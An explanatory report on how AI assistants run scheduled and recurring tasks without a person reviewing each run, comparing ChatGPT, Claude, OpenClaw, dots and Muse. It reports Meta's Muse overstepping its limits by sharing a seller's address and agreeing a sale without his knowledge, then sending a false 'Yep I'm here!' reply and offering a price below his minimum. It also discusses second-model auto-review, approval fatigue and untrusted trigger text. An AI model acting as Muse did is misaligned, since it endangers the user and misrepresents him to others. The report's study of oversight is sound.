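# Scheduled and Recurring Tasks Run by AI Assistants: Oversight When No Person Reviews Each Run

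## How a standing delegation differs from a one-off request

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can repeat a job that a person described only once, like summarizing the morning's email, writing a weekly sales report or replying to each new message in a channel. The assistant starts work at a set time or when something happens, and usually nobody is watching. Companies call this feature scheduled tasks, routines, automations or always-on agents. The work is often the same as what people ask for in a chat window. The difference is how much of it a person sees, and how soon.

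In this report, an AI assistant is a language model joined to tools. The model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and the tools let it act on what it produces. They may include a web browser, a store of files, a computer in a data centre, and connectors, which let the assistant read from or act in outside services such as Gmail or Slack. A chatbot with no tools can only draft a bad email, but an assistant with a Gmail connector can also send it.

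A one-off request, the familiar way to use an AI assistant, is a single instruction from a person who is there to see the result. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives typical examples, such as a briefing on upcoming client meetings and a slide deck comparing three competitors. A standing delegation is lasting permission for the assistant to act repeatedly for a person without a new request each time. It often takes the form of a scheduled task, which is a saved instruction that the assistant carries out at set times, or an event-triggered task, which it carries out when something happens, such as the arrival of an email. A run is one execution of a task, from trigger to result, and a background run is one that takes place while the user is not watching.

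A standing delegation continues after each run, and the next run starts whether or not anyone has looked at the last. The boundary is a little blurred because a one-off request can also be scheduled or run with nobody watching. A person can ask for a long piece of work and go to lunch. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can tell it to clean up a piece of code in two weeks' time; according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, the job runs once and the schedule then turns off.

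### From reminders to always-on agents

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Tasks for paying subscribers in January 2025. *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) gave modest examples that each end in a message to the user: a daily reminder to practise the guitar and an overview of the financial news at market close. Anthropic added recurring browser tasks to its Chrome extension in November 2025 and scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, its product for office work, on February 25, 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Early uses included morning briefings and weekly spreadsheet updates, according to The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks*. Routines in Claude Code followed on April 14. A user configures a routine once, and it then starts on a schedule, on a call from another program or in response to an event (Anthropic, *Introducing routines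 in Claude Code*, 2026). In July Anthropic began moving Cowork sessions to its own servers, so that scheduled tasks, which had previously stopped when the user closed the laptop, could run with no device online.

In autumn 2026, three companies introduced agents with broader responsibilities: Meta released Muse on September 8, OpenAI released dots on September 29, and Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on October 21. A scheduled task repeats one saved instruction, whereas a dot keeps working toward a goal between conversations. Its owner sets the goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The assistant also chooses some of its jobs. At first, individual buyers needed a Pro plan, which cost $100 a month or more according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *Dots opens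 up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the limited launch to the computing power dots need and a wish to learn how people use them. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots worldwide to ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan.

A great many people could set up a recurring task with an AI assistant, but it is harder to say how many have. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had started using Muse and that roughly a quarter of them used it daily, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. The other users matter too, because an always-on agent can keep working for someone who doesn't open the app that day. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands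 Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Even free accounts can keep up to three scheduled tasks active, according to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (October 2026 version). But when OpenAI gave the feature its own page in ChatGPT in June 2026, Engadget's reporter admitted in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* to never having thought to ask a chatbot to do something later, and guessed that many readers hadn't either.

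### Why people want it

People set up standing delegations so that work gets done without anyone having to remember it. A Friday report that somebody has to request each week tends to get missed in busy weeks, which may be when it matters. Dina Powell McCormick, a Meta executive, has said that small businesses using Muse report getting back one to three hours a day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. This is Meta's account of what its own customers told it, so it is not a sound basis for staffing plans, but it is believable that the businesses save some time.

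An assistant with lasting access can also notice what its owner missed, which one-off requests do poorly because a person has to know what to ask for. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a case from OpenAI in which a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. OpenAI's later examples, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, include an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a $300 price drop on a television a few weeks after its owner bought it.

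Vendors choose their own examples, but some outsiders report similar experiences. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* describes how Muse found an important message that the reviewer, Lance Ulanoff, had overlooked in his inbox. Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, set up a dot almost by accident and began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her, without having entered anything else. These are two technology journalists' impressions, and they don't show how often such agents raise false alarms or miss things. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* notes that Anthropic concedes Duet can misjudge urgency. Still, both journalists describe a real service that requires the assistant to work while its owner is not working.

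### Five points of supervision

A person who makes a one-off request supervises it at five points, mostly without thinking of this as supervision:

1. Choosing to ask now. The person judges that the job is worth doing at this moment.
2. Knowing the present circumstances. The person words the request in the light of what is going on today.
3. Watching the steps. The person can see what the assistant opens and does, and can interrupt.
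4. Reading the result. The person sees what came out and can correct it.
5. Deciding whether to continue. Nothing more happens unless the person asks again.

In an invented example, the owner of a small shop asks an assistant at 8:00 on a Tuesday to read the shop's inbox and sales dashboard, post a summary to the team channel and answer routine customer emails. She asks because the shop opens at nine and the staff want the figures. The courier phoned at 7:30 to say that today's parcels will leave a day late, so she adds a line about the delay. While the assistant works, she sees it start a stock reply to a customer whose order arrived broken. That email isn't routine, so she stops the reply and writes to the customer herself. She then reads the summary, finds a refund counted as a sale and corrects it before the staff arrive. The job is over by 8:10, and if it was more trouble than it was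 worth, she doesn't ask again on Wednesday.

None of this took a policy or a procedure. The owner was there, and each check came with being there.

### The same morning on a schedule

Suppose she now saves the instruction as a scheduled task for every weekday at 8:00 and leaves the inbox, the dashboard and the team channel connected. The assistant and the work stay the same, but most of the supervision is lost. The oversight gap is this lost supervision, which a one-off request gets simply because a person makes it and a standing delegation gets only if somebody arranges it.

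She now chooses to ask only once, on the evening she sets up the task. After that, it runs automatically about 260 times a year. One run falls on Christmas Day 2026, a Friday, when the shop is closed and nobody would have thought to ask for a sales summary. In some products, the user may not make even that first choice explicitly. According to OpenAI's help page, connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may automatically add a weekly finances update that the user did not create.

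A standing delegation also loses almost all of the owner's knowledge of the day's circumstances. The assistant can read today's email and figures, but it has no access to what she heard in a phone call. When a customer writes on Tuesday to ask when a parcel will leave, the assistant gives the usual answer, which is wrong that day. Anthropic sensibly advises people who write routines to make the prompt self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. This helps with circumstances they can foresee. The owner could have written "check the courier's website for delays first", but she could not have listed every circumstance that would have led her to word the request differently.

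The owner can still watch the steps. A Claude Code user can follow a run in the browser in real time, and the December update to dots added a view in which owners can track work in progress and stop it. But the owner set up the schedule so that she could do something else at 8:00, and if she watches every run, it saves her only some typing. Some products partly restore this check by pausing for her approval before certain actions, under rules that vary a good deal.

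Of the checks a person makes on a one-off request, reading the result carries over best to a scheduled task. Cowork runs each scheduled task as its own session, which the user can open afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* (November 2026), and ChatGPT can send a notification by email or to a phone. But the user reads the result later than with a one-off request, and reading it is now optional. If the owner opens the summary at eleven, her staff have already worked from it for two hours and the customers have received the replies. Messages that a Claude Code routine posts through a linked Slack account also appear as the user's own, so staff in a shop that worked this way might reasonably assume that the owner had read the summary.

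People then read even less as they get used to delegating. In the column *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026), a technology writer who has agents sort his email, describes this happening to him. At first he did not trust their summaries and kept checking the inbox himself. After a few months he was comfortable handing it over, largely because the agents were good at identifying what mattered. He still turns down every reply they draft because he wants to know what he is telling people in his own name. That limit is sensible, but it does not cover omissions. If the agents leave a message out, he may never find out that it came. He gets summaries of the same inbox from Muse, dots and Duet, so he has more cross-checking than most people will. This is one man's experience, and a cheerful one. But his own checking lapsed because the agents were doing well, so a person would be least likely to see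 a later mistake after a run of good results.

The owner still decides whether the work continues, but a scheduled task keeps running by default, along with any fault in it, whereas a one-off request ends unless she makes another. She can pause, edit or delete the task at any time, but she has to remember to do so, and the schedule appealed to her because she would not have to think about the task. Products reduce this problem somewhat. OpenAI may pause inactive tasks automatically. Its monitoring tasks, which watch for a change and report it, stop once they meet an end condition that the user has defined, but a daily summary has no natural end condition.

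A careless one-off request may be about as unsupervised while it runs as a scheduled task, because people skim a plan, approve it and look away. Since November 2025, users of Claude's Chrome extension have been able to approve a whole workflow in advance and let it run to the end without further questions. The two differ more in other respects. Even a careless person who makes a one-off request has chosen when to make it, knows roughly what the circumstances are that day, and has to act again before anything further happens.

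The size of the gap also depends on the job. If the shop's owner had asked only for the summary, a mistake would mislead a few colleagues, who can check the dashboard themselves. But a wrong reply to a customer's email reaches someone outside the shop who has no reason to doubt it and no dashboard to check.

Frequency also affects whether an owner can review every run. A conscientious owner could keep up with one summary each weekday for years. Her workload could grow sharply if she changed the task so that the assistant answered each customer email as it arrived. As of October 2026, OpenAI lets the event-triggered tasks on one account run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. At that daily limit, an owner who spent one minute on each result would be reading for twelve hours a day.

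## What happens in a run, from trigger to report

The shop owner's 8:00 task goes through the same steps every weekday. At 8:00, software sends the model her saved instruction and some other information, then carries out the actions the model requests. It then stores the result and may notify her. Products handle these steps differently, and the most important difference for supervision is whether a run gets a fresh session or joins a conversation the user is already having. A session is one continuous exchange with the model, including its history of messages and tool results.

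OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, provides a fourth design alongside ChatGPT tasks, Claude Cowork tasks and Claude Code routines. People run OpenClaw themselves and talk to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, its "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs the user's attention.

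### Instruction, trigger and machine

The saved instruction is usually a few sentences of plain language plus some settings. According to Anthropic, the settings for a routine include the connectors, the model, the level of internet access and the code repositories to work on. Anthropic now calls routines "cloud scheduled tasks", although the old name remains in some menus. The model receives the saved wording again at every run, so it has to interpret any vague phrase each time. If the owner wrote "answer routine emails", the model may treat one kind of email as routine on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

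The heartbeat comes with a default instruction, which the user can replace. It tells the agent to follow a short checklist if there is one, not to revive tasks from earlier chats, and to give a fixed reply if nothing needs attention.

Most runs start at a scheduled time. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes how this works in Hermes, another personal agent. Every 60 seconds, the scheduler loads its list of jobs and selects those that are due. For each one, it opens a new session, runs the prompt, delivers the response and calculates the next run time. Only running the prompt involves the language model, and ordinary software handles the rest.

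A run may not start when its owner intended. A routine set for 9:00 can start several minutes late, and Anthropic suggests 9:07 to people who want a punctual start. Custom schedules can be off by hours, because Claude Code reads them in Coordinated Universal Time unless they name a time zone. An owner in New York who entered 8:00 without a time zone would get her summary at 3:00 a.m. in winter and 4:00 a.m. in summer.

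Other runs start in response to an event. Bonifacic (2026), in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*, reported in August that paying ChatGPT users could set a task to start when there was activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub (a service where programmers store and review code). A Gmail task can respond to every new message or only to those with a certain sender or subject. A company's monitoring system can start a routine when errors exceed a threshold and send it the text of the alert. Anthropic labels that text as untrusted, and Claude should act on it only if the saved prompt says so.

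The owner chooses when the assistant works if it runs on a schedule, but when emails trigger the runs, anyone who writes to the shop can start one at any hour, as often as the limits allow.

The run then needs a computer, and Cowork tasks and routines normally use Anthropic's servers. But if a Cowork user picks a folder on their laptop for the task to work in, the task runs only while the laptop is awake and the Claude app is open. ChatGPT tasks that need local files have a similar restriction. OpenClaw's scheduler is part of a program called the Gateway, so scheduled tasks run only while the user keeps that program running.

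### A fresh session or the user's own conversation

At the start of a run, the model has no information about the user's affairs except what the software puts into its input. It can look up more with its tools, but only if something in that input prompts it to.

Cowork tasks and routines start a new session for each run. (A routine that belongs to a project, Anthropic's workspace for continuing work, can instead pick up an existing thread.) The model receives the saved instruction, the available tools and, in a routine, a new copy of each repository. Suppose the owner tells Claude in Tuesday's session that it counted a refund as a sale. Wednesday's run may well make the same mistake because her correction is only in Tuesday's session, so she should add it to the saved instruction.

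Anthropic has changed how routines handle updates to a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). When it introduced routines in April 2026, it described one session for each pull request, with later comments and test failures going into that same session. According to its current documentation, each update starts an independent session, so the second run has no record of what the first one wrote unless it reads the comments on the pull request.

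The heartbeat, by contrast, runs by default in the agent's main session, where the user also chats with the agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the January 2026 version of OpenClaw in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. At the start of a session, OpenClaw loaded files containing the agent's instructions, its persona, facts about its owner and its long-term notes. The conversation then built up on top of these. When a heartbeat came due, the model processed it much as it would another message from the user.

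This gives the agent some of the context about the day that a standing delegation otherwise loses. If the owner had mentioned in the same chat at 7:30 that the courier would be a day late, a heartbeat at 8:00 could take that into account, whereas a fresh session would have no record of it.

Sharing a session uses far more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat takes about 100,000 tokens when it carries the full conversation, and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens instead of at most 240,000. OpenClaw also warns that if a user assigns a cheaper model to the heartbeat, the main chat may stay on that model afterwards, and the next message may fail because the conversation is too long for it. More seriously, material the agent read in the background can contaminate its later answers. OpenClaw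 users can avoid much of this by giving each heartbeat a fresh session, but that is not the default.

Each ChatGPT task belongs to a conversation and pauses if the user archives or deletes that conversation. OpenAI does not specify on its help page how much of the conversation an ordinary run can read, so a user who wants every run to follow an instruction or limit should write it into the task.

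### Tool calls and the result

Once the model has its input, it works in a loop. It requests an action, such as a search of the inbox, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then requests another action or finishes. In the shop, the loop might include opening the dashboard, reading a dozen emails, posting the summary and sending several replies. Whether the run stops for approval before it sends anything depends on the product and the owner's settings.

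Some products limit the tools or time available to a background run. OpenAI's dots do unrequested research while their owners are away, but only with read-only tools, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、24時間働くAI担当者「dots」リリースへ。チャットで仕事を頼めばクラウドPCで作業* (2026). During this research, a dot cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app, or operate a computer or browser. By default, OpenClaw stops a heartbeat that is still running after ten minutes.

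When a run ends, the routine's history records it as succeeded, failed or cancelled, and users can easily misread this status. Anthropic cautions that it describes how the session ended and does not show whether Claude did the job. If a routine could not reach the sales dashboard, wrote a paragraph explaining this and stopped normally, the run would count as a success. The owner would find the explanation in the transcript if she opened the run.

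OpenClaw now keeps a more useful record of its automations, which are scheduled jobs that include the heartbeat. Since the release described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the history has recorded separately whether the job ran, whether its result reached its destination, and whether the whole request was completed. If the agent writes a sales summary but can't post it to Slack, the history shows that the work was done but the request wasn't completed.

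### The four designs side by side

| | ChatGPT tasks | Claude Cowork tasks | Claude Code routines | OpenClaw heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Clock; Gmail, Slack or GitHub event | Clock, or the user on demand | Clock; GitHub event; call from other software | Clock; some events, such as the end of a background command |
| **Machine** | Cloud, or the user's computer for local files | Anthropic's servers, or the user's computer for a local folder | Anthropic's servers or the organization's own | Wherever the user runs OpenClaw |
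| **Session** | Tied to a conversation | New for each run | New for each run, except in some projects | The user's main conversation, by default |
| **Most frequent schedule** | Hourly if paid, daily if free | Hourly | Hourly | Set by the user; 30 minutes by default |
| **How the user learns of a result** | Push notification, email or both | List of past runs | Run history | Direct message, only if something needs attention |
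| **Kept for the next run** | Findings of earlier runs, in monitoring tasks | Saved instruction; files in a chosen folder | Saved instruction; changes already made to the code | Conversation history and a private checklist |

OpenClaw adds the checklist in the last column to the prompt at each heartbeat, and the agent can replace the entire text during a run. For example, an agent waiting for a supplier's answer can leave itself a note to look for it next time. But the agent is then partly writing its own instructions, so an owner who wants to know what the next heartbeat will do has to read the current checklist as well as the one she wrote.

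### How often and how many

As of October 2026, OpenAI limits active tasks to three for Free and Go accounts, five for Plus, ten for Business and Edu, and fifteen for Pro and Enterprise. Fifteen hourly tasks would produce 360 runs a day. The daily limit of 720 event-triggered runs equals the hourly limit of 30 over 24 hours. ChatGPT may group several events into one run, so it can handle more emails than there are runs.

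When Anthropic launched routines, it allowed 5 runs a day on its Pro plan, 15 on Max and 25 on Team and Enterprise. The current documentation describes hourly limits instead, and Claude Code rejects any schedule more frequent than once an hour. GitHub events also have hourly caps, and Claude Code drops any events over the cap until the hour is up. A team that relies on a routine to review every pull request will therefore miss reviews on its busiest days, when people have the least time to notice.

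Limits like these can contain costs and runaway loops, but they are far too high to keep the work within what one person can read. Automatic expiry, a smaller feature, does more for oversight. In an open Claude Code session, a user can type /loop to repeat a prompt as often as every minute, with up to 50 scheduled tasks in the session. These recurring tasks delete themselves after seven days, which, as Anthropic points out, limits how long a forgotten loop can run. The user then has to decide again whether the work is worth continuing. A longer expiry period, perhaps three months, would suit a daily summary well.

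### What silence means

People notice when a daily summary doesn't arrive. If the sales figures aren't in the team channel by 8:15, somebody will ask where they are. Monitoring tasks are supposed to be quiet most of the time, so a missed run looks the same as a run that found nothing.

In ChatGPT, a monitoring task checks periodically for a change and notifies the user only when it finds a relevant one. OpenAI's example is an hourly check of Gmail for news of a package. Each run can use the results of earlier runs to tell a new delivery notice apart from one already reported. IT Brief New Zealand distinguishes these periodic checks from event-driven automation. The difference matters because an hourly check can detect a change up to an hour late. Runs that post nothing can still use up part of the plan's allowance.

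So if a week passes without a notification, the user would like to conclude that nothing relevant happened. But several other explanations produce the same silence:

- The model saw the change and judged it irrelevant.
- The task paused because it was inactive or needed the user to do something.
- The connection to Gmail lapsed.
- ChatGPT sent a notification, but the user's browser or phone blocked it.

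When an OpenClaw agent finds nothing worth reporting, it replies NO_REPLY, and the software sends the user no message. Older set-ups use HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw still accepts at the start or end of a message. If 300 characters or fewer remain once HEARTBEAT_OK is removed, OpenClaw discards the whole message. This rule is meant to discard pleasantries, but it can also discard news. For example, if an agent wrote "The refund for order 212 is two days overdue" and added HEARTBEAT_OK out of habit, the owner would never see the message.

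In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default destination for alerts was "none", so an agent could find a problem and tell nobody unless its owner had chosen where to send alerts. The current default is a direct message to the owner. If OpenClaw can't identify an owner to write to, it skips the run. It also skips scheduled heartbeats outside the hours that the user has set, while the agent is busy with other work, and when the checklist exists but is effectively empty. An owner looking at their phone can't tell which of these happened.

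Silence from a monitoring task is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to report, unless the user has some other sign that the task is running. The simplest remedy is to ask for a short daily message, even when there is no news, that gives the time of the last check and what it covered. OpenClaw has a setting that shows the older all-clear replies, though at 48 a day, anyone would soon learn to ignore them. A daily message can still misreport what the inbox contains, but if it doesn't arrive, the owner knows something is wrong. She can also test the whole chain by sending the shop an email that should trigger an alert.

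### Runs missed while the computer is off

Tasks that run in the cloud avoid the most common interruption, a closed laptop. When tasks on the user's own machine miss a scheduled run, developers have to decide whether the product should run them late, run them several times to catch up, or skip them.

When the computer wakes, Claude Code's desktop app looks back over seven days and starts one catch-up run for the most recent time that a task missed, discarding older ones, according to Anthropic. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes a similar rule for Cortex Code, the company's coding assistant, which marks the late run as a catch-up in its history. A /loop task does not make up runs it missed while its session was closed. After a restart, OpenClaw gives overdue agent jobs a new time instead of starting them all at once, according to its *How automations work*. If the Gateway was running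 but the computer slept through several scheduled times, OpenClaw merges them.

A single catch-up run prevents a flood of stale messages, but it can leave some days unreported. If the shop's computer is off for six days and the instruction is "summarize yesterday's sales", the catch-up run covers only one of them. The instruction "summarize all sales since the last summary in the team channel" would cover all six, because even a fresh session can look up when the last summary appeared.

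Anthropic notes that a task set for 9:00 a.m. might run at 11:00 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. That delay is harmless for a summary, but a reply telling a customer that a parcel will leave "this afternoon" would be wrong by then. Anthropic suggests addressing late runs in the prompt, for example by telling Claude to skip the work after 5:00 p.m. and report what it missed.

Cloud tasks get interrupted too, usually by a lapsed connection. If a routine's link to GitHub expires, Claude Code skips its runs for up to 72 hours. The routine resumes if the user reconnects within that time. Otherwise it turns off, and the user has to turn it back on. The desktop app lists skipped local runs in a history that the user has to open, with the reason for each, such as a sleeping computer or an earlier run that was still going.

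### Running the task by hand first

OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running a task once in a regular chat before scheduling it. The user corrects the result until it looks right, then tells ChatGPT in the same chat when to run the task again. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a brief on each of the day's meetings, drawn from Google Calendar and Gmail. In the first prompt, the user asks for links to the original emails and events, and tells ChatGPT to flag missing details and show the briefs before doing anything else. In the second, the user schedules the task for every weekday at 9:00 and tells ChatGPT not to send messages or change events.

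This is good advice because the user fully supervises one run when supervision is most useful. On the first day, the shop's owner would see that the refund had been counted as a sale and fix the instruction, rather than finding the error after some of her staff had used the wrong total for a month. The links also make later briefs quick to check.

OpenClaw builds a similar trial into the product. When a user has asked for much the same job several times, the agent offers to schedule it and restates the task and time in plain words. If the user agrees, the agent creates the job, immediately runs it once, and delivers the result to the same conversation. If the test fails, the agent removes the job. The job is active from the start, and OpenClaw's reason for this is persuasive. If a job stayed inactive until the user confirmed it, and the user forgot, it would never run or raise an alarm, because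 OpenClaw's safeguards cover only active jobs. Those safeguards switch off a recurring job after ten failures in a row.

One successful trial shows that the task works on one day's material. OpenAI suggests that users with an empty calendar change the date to a day with meetings, which makes for a better demonstration but leaves the empty day untested. Users should also try an awkward date, such as a public holiday, to see whether the assistant reports that there is nothing to do or pads out a brief. They should also check that the saved task contains the corrections made in the chat.

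Testing a task that acts on the outside world has real effects. If the owner tests her whole morning routine, real customers get the replies, so she should first have the assistant draft them for her to read. Anthropic recommends a trial run of local tasks so that the user can watch for permission requests and grant lasting approval, which keeps later runs from stalling when nobody is there to answer.

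## Approving actions when nobody is present

At 8:04 the assistant has read the shop's inbox and drafted a reply to a customer who wants to exchange a jumper for a larger size. Sending the reply would be a write action, meaning an action that changes something outside the assistant, such as sending a message, deleting a file or buying something. If the owner were at the screen, the product could show her the draft and ask. But she is on a bus, and the product has four options:

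- wait, so that the run stops until she answers
- skip the reply and finish the rest of the job
- let a second model approve or refuse the reply
- proceed and send it

Most products use more than one of these, depending on the action and on settings that the owner may have chosen months earlier.

### What each option costs the shop

Waiting for approval protects the customer from a bad reply, but it also delays every later step in the run. If the assistant reaches the inbox before the sales dashboard, the staff open at nine without their figures because a reply about a jumper is still awaiting approval. The owner can prevent this by putting the sales summary first in the instruction. She has less control over how old the reply is when she approves it. If she looks at her phone at eleven, the message is already three hours old, and "your parcel leaves this morning" may no longer be true.

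If the assistant skips an action that needs approval, the rest of the run stays on time. The summary still goes out at 8:10, but three replies stay unsent. This does little harm if the assistant reports the unsent replies and attaches the drafts. Otherwise, the owner assumes her customers have their answers. This is a silent failure, a run that goes wrong without any error or alert reaching her. Skipping a step can also leave a job half done. For example, if the assistant is told to email a customer about a refund and then mark the order as settled, but skips only the email, the order looks settled although the customer has heard nothing.

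If a second model reviews each reply, the run can continue without the owner. The second model can compare the reply with the owner's instruction and might catch one that includes another customer's address. But it works from much the same information as the first model. Neither has a record of the courier's 7:30 phone call, so the second model would probably approve a polite but incorrect message about today's parcels.

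Proceeding without approval is the least trouble when the action is right, but when it's wrong, the mistake reaches a customer before the owner can see it. The harm depends largely on whether she can undo it. She can remove a wrong label from an email in a second, but she can't take back a message that promised a refund, and the customer may reasonably hold her to it.

Whether the assistant should wait for approval therefore depends on the action, even within one morning's work. The assistant can send the summary without approval because the staff can check it against the dashboard. A refund should wait for the owner's approval, even if her bus ride delays it.

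### What the products do

According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT task may need approval to send a message or change external data, in which case it pauses until the user reviews the action. Whether approval is needed depends on the permissions that the user, or the administrator of a company account, has set for the app. OpenAI advises users whose event-triggered task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval. So if the shop's assistant answers emails as they arrive, one unapproved reply about a jumper could hold up replies to later customers.

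Claude Cowork offers more choice, because the user sets an approval mode for each scheduled task. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", the user decides. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action for safety before it runs, and if Claude blocks one, it looks for a safer approach or asks the user. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions. In every mode, Claude asks before permanently deleting files. Users can also set an individual connector tool to "Always ask". According to Anthropic, a scheduled task that uses such a tool may then wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The difference would matter to the shop at nine o'clock, so the owner should do a test run to find out which happens.

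Anthropic also advises users not to schedule tasks that send messages on their behalf, make purchases or take other actions that are difficult to undo. By that standard, the shop could schedule its summary but not its replies to customers. Anthropic sells the feature, but its advice is cautious, and it is right for anyone who hasn't yet seen a few weeks of results.

As of July 2026, Claude Code routines show no approval prompts during a run and include all of the user's connectors by default. According to Anthropic, Claude can use every tool in those connectors without asking, including those that can write data. A user who connected Gmail months ago to look up invoices would have to remember to remove it from a new routine that has nothing to do with email.

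Routines do have one good restraint, which applies to code. By default, Claude can only add its changes to separate branches, which are parallel versions of the code, with names that begin with "claude/". The run can finish without waiting for approval, and the main version stays the same until a person reviews the proposed changes and decides to merge them. The nearest equivalent in the shop is a folder of drafts. For ordinary correspondence, this is often better than any of the four options, although it saves the owner less time.

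OpenAI's dots combine all of these approaches. Their unprompted background research is read-only, so it needs no approval. For other work, dots have built-in rules about when to act independently and when to ask, Engadget reports. Users can add Custom Rules that set which actions a dot can take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains that this check, called auto-review, covers actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. Auto-review compares these actions with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

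In OpenAI's example, a television drops in price. The dot checks the retailer's price-match policy on its own, then waits for the owner's approval before starting a refund request, the one step that involves somebody else.

Writing good rules requires thinking about what a permission might cover. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, published when dots reached ChatGPT Plus, suggests telling the dot that a budget is a spending limit, not an instruction to buy. It also recommends letting the dot draft emails but requiring approval of the exact wording and recipients before it sends one. Under that rule, approval of one message doesn't extend to later ones. The lack of that last condition is roughly what went wrong for Matt Robb.

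### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse agent run his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know came to his home at night to collect a used keyboard, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Muse had agreed to the sale and given out his address without Robb's knowledge.

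NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The keyboard was on sale for 15 Canadian dollars, and the buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 p.m. He arrived at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer from Robb's account, then told Robb what had happened. The buyer had driven for half an hour, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, and Robb said he was lucky to live in a building with security.

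Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports the explanation Robb gave after an executive at Meta got involved. He said that when he asked Muse to handle the listing, it made a message template that included his pickup address. He then chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time", assuming that Muse would still check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer. Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer. Before Robb gave this explanation, Muse had appeared to ignore its limits.

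"Allow always" is a standing permission: a person approves an action once, and the approval covers all later actions of the same kind. The problem is that the product defines "the same kind" and the user has to guess what it includes. A seller expects to give out an address once, to one buyer who has agreed a price, but the software handled it like any other Marketplace message. An option to allow such messages only for this buyer, or only until this item sold, would have matched what Robb intended much better.

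His misunderstanding explains the address but not the other errors. The automatic reply said he was at home, which Muse had no way to verify and no permission setting could have made true. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this as the agent's error and didn't comment further. Even a user who fully understood the permission could therefore have had a stranger waiting outside and been expected to honour a price below their minimum.

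Robb first told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse promised to do so. Like the minimum price, this was an instruction, which works only if the model follows it. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which is a stronger remedy, though he said he would consider turning it back on.

### Why people stop reading the requests

People who are asked the same question again and again stop thinking about the answer. They click "allow" out of habit, and the approval then interrupts them without protecting them. This is the best argument against the obvious lesson from Robb's evening, that Muse should have asked him every time.

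There is good evidence of this among programmers, whose tools have asked for permission more often than most. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same habits were widespread. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half believed they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also reported becoming less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then found the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another objected that having to approve something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

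These percentages are rough because they come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, recruited through professional contacts and social media. The true figures are probably worse, since few people overstate their carelessness. Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

About three-quarters of their respondents still checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and nearly two-thirds took more care when a request was unexpected. People seem to notice what is unusual or obviously dangerous. But a scheduled task sends the shop's owner the same sort of request at the same time each morning, and after a few months the one bad draft will look a lot like the good ones.

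Constant requests for approval also lead people to remove the safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, switched to a mode with no enforced limits. Others wrote rules that were far too broad. A sizable minority inside OpenAI made much the same mistake as Robb by allowing every command that began with the word "python". Such a command can do almost anything, because Python is a general-purpose programming language.

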